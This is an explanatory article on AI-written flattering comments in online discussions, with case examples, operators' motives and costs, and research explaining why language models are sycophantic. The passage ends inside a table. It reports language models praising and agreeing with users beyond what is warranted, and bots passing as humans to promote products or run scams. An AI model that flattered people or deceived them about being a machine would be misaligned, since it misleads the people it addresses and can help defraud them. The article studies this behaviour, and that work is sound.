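# Machine-generated flattery in online discussions: how it works, how it is detected and what it does

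## What a flattering machine comment is

A flattering machine comment is a reply in which a language model praises or agrees with someone's post so that the operator can gain something. The operator is the person, firm or platform that uses the model and publishes what it writes. The poster is the person who receives the comment. A language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to write new text on request; ChatGPT runs on one. The operator may gain visibility, followers, a click on a link, a believable history for a new account or, under some payment schemes, money. Such comments appear on blogs, LinkedIn, X, the newsletter platform Substack and fan-fiction archives.

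Ryan Biddulph's *What Is an AI Generated Blog Comment?* (2026) quotes four comments from his own blog that he took to be machine-written. One begins, "This really resonated with me, especially the point about values driving the work". Another begins, "The Knicks analogy is a useful gut check." A third begins, "Trevor makes a strong point that speed is a UX [user experience] issue first".

The comment about Trevor is the easiest to analyse because its advertisement is still visible. The commenter first praises a "strong point", then agrees with it, saying they have abandoned slow blogs for that very reason. They also pick up a detail from the post, that bloggers who work on a desktop overlook how pale text looks on a phone. Only after this do they mention needing a break and a directory of film, game and music sites to spend it on, with a link that Biddulph blanked out. A closing clause connects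 the directory to fast pages. Without the link and the talk of a break, the comment would pass for a note from an attentive reader.

The other comments carry no visible advertisement, so their purpose is uncertain. Blog software commonly turns a commenter's name into a link to the commenter's own site, and the operator may want only that link. The purpose is clear in a case an academic blog described in *Hey self publishers you appear to be getting scammed* (2026). A self-publishing company responded to the blog's post about a fake literary agency with an AI-written comment that linked to the company's own page.

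The Knicks comment also mentions "Lisa's point" about emails that open with "Sir". A reader named Lisa Sicard had complained about these emails in a comment that Biddulph prints as an example of a genuine one. So the tool, or the person using it, had apparently drawn on the discussion as well as the post. Biddulph relies on his own judgment of the wording as evidence that a machine wrote any of this. He noticed "the point about" and "the line that" recurring, and he believes that some senders edit the draft by hand, adding his first name or rewriting half of it.

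In *The Comments Got Good. That's How I Knew*, Sergei Parfenov describes much the same pattern under one of his articles on dev.to, a site for programmers. The commenter repeats one of the author's phrases with approval, adds one point of nuance (often a correct one), tells a "we" story that includes a number and a product, and never really disagrees. Of the eight comments by other people, five opened by repeating a phrase with approval and four mentioned a product or company. Parfenov then collected 1,366 comments by 346 accounts under 38 popular articles. Of those accounts, 32 opened with the approving repetition, 11 left long product plugs and four followed the whole pattern.

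Four accounts in 346 is very few for something Parfenov considers pervasive on the site. He also treats the words "exactly the kind of", which 13 accounts used, as a sign of one model behind many names, but this evidence is even weaker because plenty of people write that phrase and he had no older comments to compare. He admits that he cannot prove any single account is a bot. His description of the form is still useful, and apart from the number, it closely fits Biddulph's comment about Trevor.

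Some comments end in a question meant to provoke an answer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained of automated replies on Twitter, now X, that add such a question to banal commentary. He learned that the trade name for the software is "reply guy tools". The question can also be the first step of a fraud. Archive of Our Own (AO3), a large fan-fiction site, warns its writers about spammers who pose as illustrators and praise a story, or ask about it, until the writer replies. The spammers then move the conversation off the site and charge for artwork that is AI-generated or does not exist.

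### What changed from "Great post!"

Praise spam used to be easy to spot. Eric Priezkalns, who publishes Commsrisk, a website about telecoms risk, became suspicious when a new follower answered his gloomy LinkedIn post about crime with "nice share, thanks for the update". His article *AI Comment Spam Appears on LinkedIn* lists about twenty other comments that the same account left within 24 hours, including "Well said!" and "Awesome update!" Some added a second sentence that rearranged a few words from the post. He inferred from the formulaic wording and the number of comments that a machine had written them.

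Fan-fiction authors recognized bot comments in a similar way. Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) reports that one author, Ding, doubted a comment because it mentioned nothing from her story, and she found that other writers had received the same message. Fanlore's *AO3 Comment Bots* includes an author's complaint that a bot had called a story heart-warming although everyone in it died.

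An operator who gives the model the post itself avoids these mistakes. Writer Beware (2026), a watchdog blog for authors, found that AI-generated plot details and lavish praise in the marketing emails that flooded writers in 2025 made it seem that the sender had read the book. A restated detail in a comment works on a blogger for the same reason. Before language models, it was decent evidence that someone had spent time on the text, because there was hardly an easier way to produce it. Priezkalns's argument about cost therefore applies to specific comments as well as generic ones. If an extra message costs nothing, an operator can profit from enormous numbers of them even when hardly anyone responds.

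Most operators want engagement, meaning the views, votes, likes, replies and follows that a post or comment receives. Platforms use counts of these reactions to decide how widely to show a post, and people were manipulating the counts by hand before they had language models to write the comments. *'Even an emoji is better'* (Mollman, 2023) described LinkedIn users who wrote "commenting for reach" under other people's posts, without pretending to have anything to add.

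On most large platforms, software decides which comments under a post a visitor sees first, which is called comment ranking. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that LinkedIn sorts comments by "most relevant" by default and has begun showing comments it suspects are AI-generated lower in the order, without deleting them.

Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* lists the signals Facebook uses to rank comments. They include whether a comment is relevant to the post, has a respectful tone or asks a question, and how many likes it has. Comments that look low-effort, repetitive or off-topic rank lower. On Instagram, a comment ranks higher if the viewer is less likely to report it, according to Meta's *Instagram Comments AI system*.

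A polite comment that restates part of the post and ends in a question would do well on several of those signals, whereas "Great post!" would look low-effort. An operator using only trial and error on Facebook would probably arrive at something similar, but this does not prove that anyone designed the newer comments around ranking. Meta gives no weights for the signals, and the specimens above come from a blog and a programmers' site, where Facebook's system does not rank comments.

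### Who is behind the comment

In the mildest arrangement, a person looks at a post and lets a tool draft the reply. Magic Reply, a browser extension that cost $10 a month in early 2024, did this for X and LinkedIn. *This new AI tool promises to build your social media clout*, a column in Fast Company Middle East, describes its replies as mostly "positive, enthusiastic echoes of affirmation", with a few blunders. When a public-speaking coach posted advice on handling big presentations, the tool suggested wishing the coach good luck with them. Whether such a reply counts as a flattering machine comment depends on how the person uses the draft. Someone who reads it, agrees with it and posts it has used a writing aid, but someone who clicks through fifty drafts to gain followers is an operator in the full sense.

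LinkedIn allows AI help with writing comments so long as they represent "your voice and your perspectives", according to a May 2026 statement quoted in PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*. It objects to comments posted through a script or browser plugin "without any human oversight or review", as a LinkedIn vice-president put it in a quote published by Social Media Today.

An account that works this way while passing for a person is a covert bot. A new writer on Substack probably encountered one. An account with 2,000 followers left a warm comment on the writer's first essay, and the writer thanked it and subscribed. About a week later, the same comment appeared under a stranger's essay. The writer tells the story in *Someone is Using AI to Exploit Lonely Writers on Substack* and guesses, from the comments alone, that the account was instructed to encourage briefly, compliment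 the framing, appeal to personal authority, and keep the tone casual with a spelling mistake or two. The account gained more than 1,000 subscribers in the two weeks before the post went up, but outsiders can't tell how many came from the comments.

A disclosed bot is an automated account labeled as one. The platform itself may run it, as the Chinese microblogging site Weibo does with its comment bot. On SocialAI, an app that appeared in 2024, the user is the only human. According to techyes' *SocialAI*, each user picks types of chatbot followers, such as "supporters" or "skeptics", which reply to whatever the user posts. The user knows the replies are automated, but the chatbots' admiration is still fixed before the post is written.

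Operators of covert bots choose the attitude in the same way, and praise is one of several options. In December 2024, Willison's *Disagreement bots* published part of one bot's leaked instructions, which called for "clear and respectful disagreement" in under 300 characters.

These arrangements have no sharp boundaries. Parfenov puts them on a scale that runs from typing a comment oneself, through asking a tool to polish or write it, to using an agent that posts while its owner never opens the thread. Biddulph's suspected hand-editors would fall somewhere in the middle. The person who receives the comment sees only its words, which could have come from any point on the scale.

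### Courtesy and flattery

Biddulph also prints comments he considers genuine, and some are blander than the machine ones. Joy Healey tells him she has always found his posts informative and helpful. Another reader ends with "Thanks for sharing!", which is close to the phrase that gave away the account on Priezkalns's post. Warmth or a stock phrase therefore isn't enough to make a comment flattery. People thank each other out of habit, and readers don't usually take that as a judgment of the post.

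Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, draw on research about human conversation to define flattery as overt, excessive and often strategic praise that plays on someone's vanity to win a benefit. They point out that a flatterer can get every fact right and still exaggerate the merits or leave out the faults.

A related term for language models is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise its user more than the case warrants. Social sycophancy protects a person's self-image, by validating them or accepting their framing, where no factual answer is at stake. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for telling sycophancy from good manners. The user must have expressed a belief, preference or view of themselves; the model must move toward it, for example by offering unfounded praise; and the reply must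 become less truthful or less critical as a result. Politeness and genuine agreement do not qualify on their own. The rule is new, and the team has tried it on only 48 items. It concerns chatbots' answers to their users.

For comments, a simpler test gives mostly the same results. A comment is flattery if its praise doesn't depend on the merit of the post. Suppose the essay on Substack had contained an obvious hole in its argument. A reader who had liked the original would have written something different, or nothing, but a bot instructed to compliment the framing would still have complimented it. By this test, a comment can be flattery even when the post deserves the praise, because the fault lies in how the praise came about.

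The test also shows how far research on sycophancy applies here. Du and colleagues note that a chatbot has no motive for praising its user and usually does so in private, whereas human flatterers want something and often perform before an audience. A flattering machine comment has both an audience and a motive, which the operator supplies. The model's user is the operator rather than the person praised, and the operator may have asked for the compliment, so the model can write flattery simply by following instructions. Studies of private chats can therefore help explain the wording of these comments and how a recipient may take them, but they provide little evidence about why operators post them or what onlookers make of them.

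A single comment seldom shows whether its praise depended on anything in the post. The account's history is more useful. The account Priezkalns examined had expressed delight at both search-engine tips and an Indian film star within a day, and the one on Substack had used the same script on dozens of small writers. Comparing comments reveals less when a model tailors each one to its post. One can still check whether the account ever withholds praise, but even that can mislead, because many real people comment only on things they enjoyed. According to Fanlore, some AO3 readers worry that authors will mistake their sincere comments for spam.

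## Who posts flattering comments and what they earn

Some operators post automated replies to gain an audience, and others do it to get paid, sell something or find scam victims. Journalists and researchers have documented all of these uses, but they have seldom recorded whether the replies praised anyone, because most of them were counting accounts or tracing scams rather than studying tone.

### Reaching someone else's audience

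An account can gain followers by commenting under popular posts, where it reaches readers it did nothing to attract. X removed 42,000 accounts for automating replies with chatbots. According to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said most of them posted shallow commentary about AI "to grow accounts and receive paid promotion offers from AI tech companies". The income would come later from companies that wanted to reach the accounts' followers, not from the replies themselves.

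Bier gave no sums and did not describe the tone of the replies, so this is evidence of automation and a motive, but not of praise. The only line Bier quoted came from another spammer, who kept posting "This guy is a great trader" with an arrow pointing down. It praises a third person rather than the poster.

Political operators have taken up the same tactic. Cyabra, a company that tracks fake accounts, compared older bots with those of 2024 and 2025 for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report by a NATO-accredited research center. The older accounts mostly posted on their own pages and boosted each other. The newer ones comment under posts by influencers, journalists and public figures, in text that fits the topic and tone of the post. Fitting the tone of an angry post would mean sounding angry, so this finding is evidence of agreement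 at most, and such comments would flatter only by chance.

Praise is much better documented in professional networking, where people often comment under their own names. Magic Reply's drafts and the LinkedIn account that Priezkalns examined are examples, but neither shows whether anyone gained a client or a job.

An operator may also be testing a product. In 2024, Willison described bots that disagreed with people on Bluesky, a rival to X. Accounts there had no way to earn money from a following, and disagreement seemed unlikely to attract one. Willison passed on another observer's theory that a software maker was refining a tool to rent out. If so, a customer could have used the same tool to post praise.

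### Payment from the platform

X began sharing revenue with users in July 2023. To qualify, an account needed a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and five million views over three months, according to Mercante (2026), in *X creates a new revenue model for creators*. Replies counted toward the payout, so someone with a qualifying account had a reason to post and provoke as many as possible.

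That ended on January 16, 2026, when X announced that it would pay only for views of posts in the main feeds of paying users. PPC Land (2026) quotes Bier's explanation that about half of all reply spam came from people who gamed the program through groups on Telegram, a messaging app, though he did not explain how X arrived at that figure. His explanation suggests that organized people were at least as much of a problem as bots. Members of a group that trades replies would have little reason to criticize each other, but Bier did not say what they wrote.

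X replaced the scheme on September 8, 2026 with a program for original content. Views of replies count toward neither the entry threshold nor earnings, according to *X deleted the program*, from the creator newsletter Web3bytes. A reply can still earn money indirectly if it attracts followers who later see the account's own posts. X has not published figures showing how much a reply used to earn.

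### The InfoFi episode

The most direct payment came from outside the platform. InfoFi, short for "information finance", was the industry's name for apps that rewarded people in cryptocurrency for posting on social media, mainly on X. The best known was Kaito. Blockworks' *Yap-to-earn takes over Twitter* explains how it worked in early 2025. Users connected their X account and crypto wallet, and Kaito scored their posts about crypto and awarded points called Yaps. The score also depended on how many influential accounts, which Kaito called "smart followers", followed the user. Yaps had no price yet, but people collected them hoping that Kaito would later hand out tokens.

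Crypto projects then began to sponsor contests on Kaito's leaderboards. Kaia (2025) offered $40,000 worth of its own token to the 100 highest-ranked posters between April 8 and May 7, 2025. It told entrants that the quality of their content mattered most, "with a lot of love towards Kaia". The points also became worth money, since holders could use them to vote on which projects got a leaderboard. In BitPinas' *Crypto's New Money Printer?*, one user valued his Yaps at $1,178 and said some projects had offered up to $2 per Yap for his vote.

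These terms favored agreeable replies. Entrants earned points for attention from influential accounts, so a guide published by ChainCatcher advised readers to comment on those accounts' posts. Because the sponsor paid the prizes, entrants had nothing obvious to gain by criticizing it. Replying also took far less work than analyzing a project's finances. Lumiterra, another sponsor, told entrants that "the more you engage, the higher you climb".

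Kaito tried to prevent this. Lumiterra warned in its instructions that Kaito weighted reactions by reputation and might give no points to a post that drew too few of them. This is stricter than the formula behind MOXIE, a reward token on the social network Farcaster. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (Yang et al., 2025) reports that MOXIE's formula gave fixed weights to posting, replying and locking up tokens, and describes it as especially easy to game. Under such a formula, a user earns the same amount for every empty reply, however many they post. Kaito's scoring may also have had flaws. Blockworks relayed claims that users had earned hundreds of Yaps by repeating the word "reply", but had not confirmed them.

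It is unclear how much of the resulting material was machine-written praise. Kaia asked for love toward Kaia, which means praise of a sponsor in posts, not praise of other users in comments. Not all the paid posters were bots, either. CommunityOne's *The Reality of Crypto Kaito and the Future of Infofi* estimates that "mercenary" posters, who posted for the reward, held 30% to 80% of the top 20 places in almost all the campaigns it examined. They wrote about 12 posts a month during a well-funded campaign, which a person could easily manage. CommunityOne sells services to crypto projects and used its own data, so the range deserves some caution.

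On January 15, 2026, X ended the arrangement by revoking the apps' access to its API, the connection through which outside software reads and posts on the site, and barring any app that pays people to post. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes Bier complaining of a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam". He expected the site to improve "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore", and offered to help the banned developers move to X's competitors.

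Kaito's token had fallen 14.5% by the time The Block published its story. The company announced that it would end Yaps and its paid leaderboards and open Kaito Studio, where brands choose the people they pay. Its founder, Yu Hu, conceded that a year of tighter entry rules had failed and that spam "largely remained" across the crypto world. He partly blamed changes to X's algorithm and competitors with few or no entry requirements. Unchained (2026) quotes Hu as writing that a scheme open to everyone was "no longer viable" and reports that a similar platform, Xeet, had stopped all its campaigns. BeInCrypto reported that Cookie, another large InfoFi company, also closed its reward system.

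By March, BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, was describing the survivors' new business as "pricing credibility" instead of paying for posts. None of these sources includes data on whether reply spam on X fell.

Spirkovski writes in *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* that bots produced 7.75 million crypto posts on January 9, and that the data company CryptoQuant attributed the surge to InfoFi. The number comes from a post by CryptoQuant's founder, Ki Young Ju, which Live Bitcoin News (2026) reproduces. Ju put the count at 7,754,367, up 1,224%, and gave it as the reason X's algorithm was suppressing posts about crypto. He did not mention InfoFi or say how he had distinguished bots from people.

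The timing also makes the attribution doubtful. A rise of 1,224% implies an earlier level of about 586,000 posts. InfoFi apps had been paying people for most of a year by then, so they don't readily explain a thirteenfold jump unless something else changed that week. The figure covers all posts with crypto keywords and doesn't show how many were replies or how many of those replies were agreeable.

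### Accounts with a past, and products to sell

A new account that recommends a product looks suspicious, so operators value accounts with a history. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* reported on a YouTuber who urged marketers to buy old Reddit accounts with high karma, the site's running score of votes an account has received. Reddit pages rank well in Google's results, so people can find a product mention long after the discussion has ended.

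The same article describes ReplyGuy, a service that advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". A customer named a product, and the service found relevant conversations and replied from its own accounts. Its examples included recommendations for a text-to-voice program and a debt-relief scheme. Reddit had already banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder showed off. 404 Media documented automated advertising, but no praise for the people ReplyGuy replied to.

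A later campaign relied on the accounts' history. Greenflux Blog's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* examines the month's top Reddit posts that mentioned UI Bakery, a tool for building business software. The accounts behind them were mostly three to six months old. They first posted cat pictures or British memes, collected roughly 500 to 2,000 karma, and then posted a story in which a competitor's product disappointed the writer and UI Bakery solved the problem. Many of the stories ended with a question to other readers.

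The posts in this case clearly contain praise, but it is for a product, and it appears in posts rather than comments. The blogger does not know who ran the accounts and explicitly does not accuse the company. Nothing proves that a machine wrote the posts. The blogger used ChatGPT to find the structure they share, and a model asked to find a pattern will usually report one, so the accounts' similar histories are the stronger evidence.

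Kind comments, like cat pictures, can earn an account goodwill and seldom get it reported. That may explain some flattering comments with no visible advertisement, like the ones on Biddulph's blog, but it is hard to confirm before an account is used. Timothy Graham, a bot researcher at Queensland University of Technology, faced this problem in ABC News' *Twitter is becoming a 'ghost town' of bots*. He had found a network of crypto accounts on X whose text was, according to his detection software, entirely AI-generated. He could only say that he suspected the network was gathering followers and letting its accounts age. The clearest cases of comments that combine praise with product placement are still the few that Parfenov found on dev.to.

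### Fraud and flirtation

Some fraudsters offer help instead of flattery. For *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) set up an account on X that posted short pleas for help during March 2024, each with one keyword such as "metamask", the name of a crypto wallet. Across ten keywords, the account drew 4,452 replies from 2,647 automated accounts. Replies to the wallet posts recommended a support address that belonged to the scammers, and several accounts often gave the same advice in slightly different words. Earlier research cited in the paper traced thefts of at least 38.4 bitcoin to this kind of fake support, making it one of the few reply schemes with documented earnings.

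The replies pretended to offer help and hardly ever needed to be warm, because a person who has just asked for help already has a reason to answer. The fake illustrators on AO3 approach writers who have asked for nothing, so they use praise to give them a reason. If this explanation is right, flattery should be most common in frauds where the operator has to start the conversation.

Malwarebytes' *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which the developer Álvaro Martínez Majado chatted with several accounts on X that advertised pages on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. The accounts opened with similar flirtatious lines and asked much the same questions about where he lived and what he did for work. One account decoded a message he had written in hexadecimal, a notation for computer data, and gave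 the one-word answer he asked for. Another, told to reply in exactly 12 characters, sent "Imnotabotfr", which has 11, and then appeared to notice the mistake.

Malwarebytes, a security company, thinks the operators probably combined a fixed script with a language model that handled anything unexpected, though it says the tests do not prove this. The flirtation itself is well documented, but it took place in conversations, where the flatterer has no audience to impress.

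OpenAI had firmer evidence of AI use in a related fraud, because the culprits were its own customers. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators prompted ChatGPT themselves for some material and left other exchanges to an automated chatbot.

### What a comment costs

Anyone can also buy comments ready-made. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga regularly tests this market. Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues at the centre used 28 fake accounts to publish 126 harmless posts on seven platforms and ordered reactions from ten sellers. They report paying €252 for 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and identified 30,011 fake accounts as the source.

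| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Bought engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte (Russia) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

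Much of what the team bought stayed up after the accounts that delivered it were gone. On VKontakte, nearly all the fake accounts disappeared, but most of their likes and comments remained. A buyer who only needs a higher count may not care that the account behind a comment no longer exists.

The sellers make modest but steady money. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced about $265,000 in payments that one apparently Russian seller received at a single crypto address in a little over two years. Another seller's address received about $124,000. Both figures include payments for every kind of engagement, and the sellers may well use other addresses.

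The team did not analyze what the comments said, so its prices are for comments of any kind, and a compliment tailored to the post could cost more. In a separate test with paid advertisements, the team spent €121 and received 17,442 comments, or about 0.7 cents each. This average is rough because Instagram accounts delivered more than three times the number ordered, while Facebook yielded less than 1% of the order and TikTok yielded none.

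Kaia's contest makes it possible to set such a price against a reward. Its $40,000, divided among 100 winners, comes to an average prize of $400. Suppose that an operator could post replies for 0.7 cents each, that a euro equals a dollar, that the winner could sell the tokens at full value, and that the operator's time is free. For *N* replies, the operator breaks even if the chance of winning an average prize is

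*N* × 0.007 ÷ 400.

A thousand replies would cost $7, so a chance of 1.75%, or one in 57, would be enough.

Most entrants probably had a much smaller chance. Spirkovski says Kaito's community of posters had 157,000 members when the ban came. If all of them had entered and shared the $40,000 equally, each would have received about 25 cents, enough to pay for 36 replies. Presumably fewer people entered the contest, but the average contestant could still have lost money on a thousand replies. The contest suited operators whose accounts already had some standing with Kaito's scoring system, unlike the throwaway accounts that sellers use.

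The operator's time affects the result far more than the price of a comment. At an assumed wage of $10 an hour, 30 hours of writing and posting over the month would raise the cost from $7 to $307, and the chance of a prize needed to break even from 1.75% to about 77%. Almost nobody could count on those odds, so a contest this size would rarely have repaid someone who wrote a thousand replies by hand.

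## Why language models praise and agree

Commenting tools commonly run on the same general-purpose language models as chatbots. These models tend to be sycophantic even when nobody has asked them to be. The usual explanation is that developers tune the models to write answers that people prefer, and people slightly prefer answers that agree with them.

### Training on human preferences

The model can already write fluent answers before this tuning begins. The developer has it write several answers to the same prompt, and raters pick the one they prefer from each pair.

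Raters can't judge every answer the model will ever write, so the developer trains a second piece of software, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, or reward. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two rewards determines how likely raters are to prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Here rA and rB are the two rewards, and exp is the exponential function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%.

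The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards. A model tuned for reward alone could start producing strange text that happens to score well, so the developer subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's behavior moves away from the original. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Suppose two answers are equally good, except that one of them also compliments the user, and raters pick that one 55 times out of 100. The formula then implies a reward gap of about 0.2, which is the natural logarithm of 55 ÷ 45. Suppose also that the original model was as likely to praise as not, and that the penalty has a weight of 0.1. If training strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty, it multiplies the odds of praise by

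exp(0.2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 7.4.

The model would now give praise in about 88% of its answers, although the raters were almost evenly split.

The result depends heavily on the penalty's weight. A weight of 0.2 would give odds of only 2.7 to 1, and a weight of 0.05 would give about 55 to 1. The result also depends on how often the original model praised. If it did so in one answer out of a thousand, the same training would leave it praising in fewer than one out of a hundred.

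*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule behind this sum and applies it to agreement with a user's false belief. Such agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers receive more reward than correcting ones. Under gentle tuning, comparing the average rewards of the two groups is enough to tell whether this will happen.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with correcting ones and still have a lower average score. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in each of nine comparisons, each comparison adds about 0.2 to agreement's total in log-odds, or 1.8 in all. If they prefer it only 5% of the time in a tenth, that subtracts 2.9. The average then favors correction because raters disliked one of the agreeing answers so strongly.

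Shapira and colleagues also checked how often real reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

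The reward models favored the truth on most of these factual questions. But a comment on someone's essay or holiday photos seldom contains a checkable fact, so a rater has less reason to mark down a pleasant exaggeration.

It is less clear why raters would favor agreement. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may find such an answer more supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be worst when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this conjecture.

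### Social sycophancy in ELEPHANT

Tests that use questions with a right answer are a poor guide to how a model will respond to a story about a family quarrel. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests for social sycophancy by looking for four habits: validating the user's feelings or point of view, being vague where clear guidance is possible, accepting a doubtful framing, and siding with the user in a conflict, whichever side the user is on.

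Most of the prompts came from advice seekers. They included 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 3,777 statements resting on an unsupported assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. Readers had decided against the poster in every case.

To test whether models take the narrator's side, the team used 1,591 posts from the same forum in which readers had judged the poster not to be in the wrong, and had a model retell each story from the other party's point of view. A model that clears the narrator in both versions is responding to who tells the story. Having different morals from Reddit's can't explain this result, since no consistent morals would clear both sides.

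GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checked each response for the other three habits. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on a sample of 450. Where human responses existed, a model's score was its rate minus the human rate.

In response to the requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for people. They avoided direct guidance in 84% of responses, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. On the posts where Reddit users had blamed the poster, the models did these things 46 percentage points more often on average than the top-voted human comments did.

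The models also told both sides they were not at fault in 48% of the paired conflicts. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for the small Llama-3-8B. Gemini validated the blamed posters about as often as human commenters did, and accepted the posters' framing less often than the commenters did. A commercial model can therefore avoid some of these behaviors, at least on this kind of prompt.

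The Reddit part of the test is unusually similar to a comment thread, because it compared the models' answers to real posts with real comments. But people go to r/AmITheAsshole to be judged, and its top-voted comments are probably harsher than those under a LinkedIn announcement or a piece of fan fiction. The gap would be smaller against a gentler human baseline. Validation also isn't the same as praise, since a response can describe someone's anger as understandable without saying anything good about them or what they wrote.

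Cheng and colleagues then looked for the habits in the kind of data developers use for preference training. In 1,445 pairs of answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers were also more often vague (58% against 54%).

These differences are small but large enough to matter, because they are about the size assumed in the calculation above. If validation in one answer of a pair were independent of validation in the other, the validating answer would win about 55% of the pairs in which only one validates. This estimate is rough, and validating answers may have won for some other reason, such as being more thorough, but it shows that a 55 to 45 preference is a realistic input.

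Preferences don't explain the acceptance of a user's framing as well. Preferred and rejected answers accepted the framing about equally often, yet the finished models accept it much more often than people do. Something other than these preferences must contribute, perhaps the text the models learned from earlier. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which tracks sycophancy across the stages of training with ELEPHANT and other tests, challenges the preference explanation in its title. The calculation shows how preference training can amplify a habit, but not where the habit began.

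### Praise and agreement in newer models

Agreement and praise don't always go together. A model can call a question brilliant and then reject the assumption behind it, or agree without offering a compliment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore treats them as separate behaviors. It counts agreement as sycophantic only if the model repeats a false claim despite giving the right answer when asked neutrally. It counts exaggerated praise as sycophantic whether or not the claim is true.

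Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured the compliments themselves. They estimate how much praise a response contains and how much the situation warrants, and count only the excess:

excess praise = max(0, observed praise - warranted praise)

The amount of praise warranted rises with the quality of what the user wrote and falls with the user's expected ability. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved an easy sum, but not an engineer who has done the same. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 12.0% of its responses, GPT-5.4 in 15.1%, Qwen3 30B in 29.0% and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%.

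The rates behind the averages vary widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of responses about chemistry and 1.3% of those about economics, but in 41.9% of responses to moral reasoning, where the rate was 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek. The team also tried sentences that sound deep but mean very little. Claude called the tension in "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" "genuinely interesting".

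Opinion pieces and personal essays are more like moral reasoning than chemistry, so the higher figures are probably the better guide to what a model would say about them. But deciding how much praise is too much takes judgment, and two experienced schoolteachers who labeled responses for the study agreed only moderately with each other and somewhat less with the researchers.

The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the broadest survey of current models. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described one of 30 decisions, such as how much of a small sum to share with a stranger, and said which way the writer was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the writer's leaning than against it, and on average each one agreed with the writers and flattered them.

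The survey, which included models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, found no trend toward more or less sycophancy since 2024. However, the researchers gave every model instructions written to imitate ChatGPT's style, so the results show how the models behave as ordinary chat assistants. The same models could behave differently in a commenting tool with different instructions.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and found much larger differences between models. The researchers asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, repeating each question 30 times, and kept only the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again, stating a preference for the opposite view but giving no argument for it. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its verdict in 5.3% of responses, and Mistral-7B,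 a small model that anyone can download, did so in 55.7%.

More capable models reversed themselves less often. This is compatible with the flat trend in Conlon and Schwardmann's survey, because a model can stick to its verdict and still choose its arguments to please. The subject mattered here too, with models giving way in 39% of responses about education and 32% about relationships, but only 7% about the environment. An operator who runs a small free model to save money may therefore get comments that agree more readily with whatever the post argues, especially on personal subjects.

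### The chat window and the API

Most people use a model through a website or an app, where the company adds its own instructions and features. Commenting tools often send text to the model through its API instead. The same prompt can produce different responses depending on which route is used.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used posts from ELEPHANT to compare responses from the API and the chat page. Through each, they gave four models 1,000 posts in which Reddit users had blamed the poster and 1,000 pairs of opposing stories. The table gives the share of responses that showed social sycophancy, with all four habits combined.

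| Model | Chat page | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
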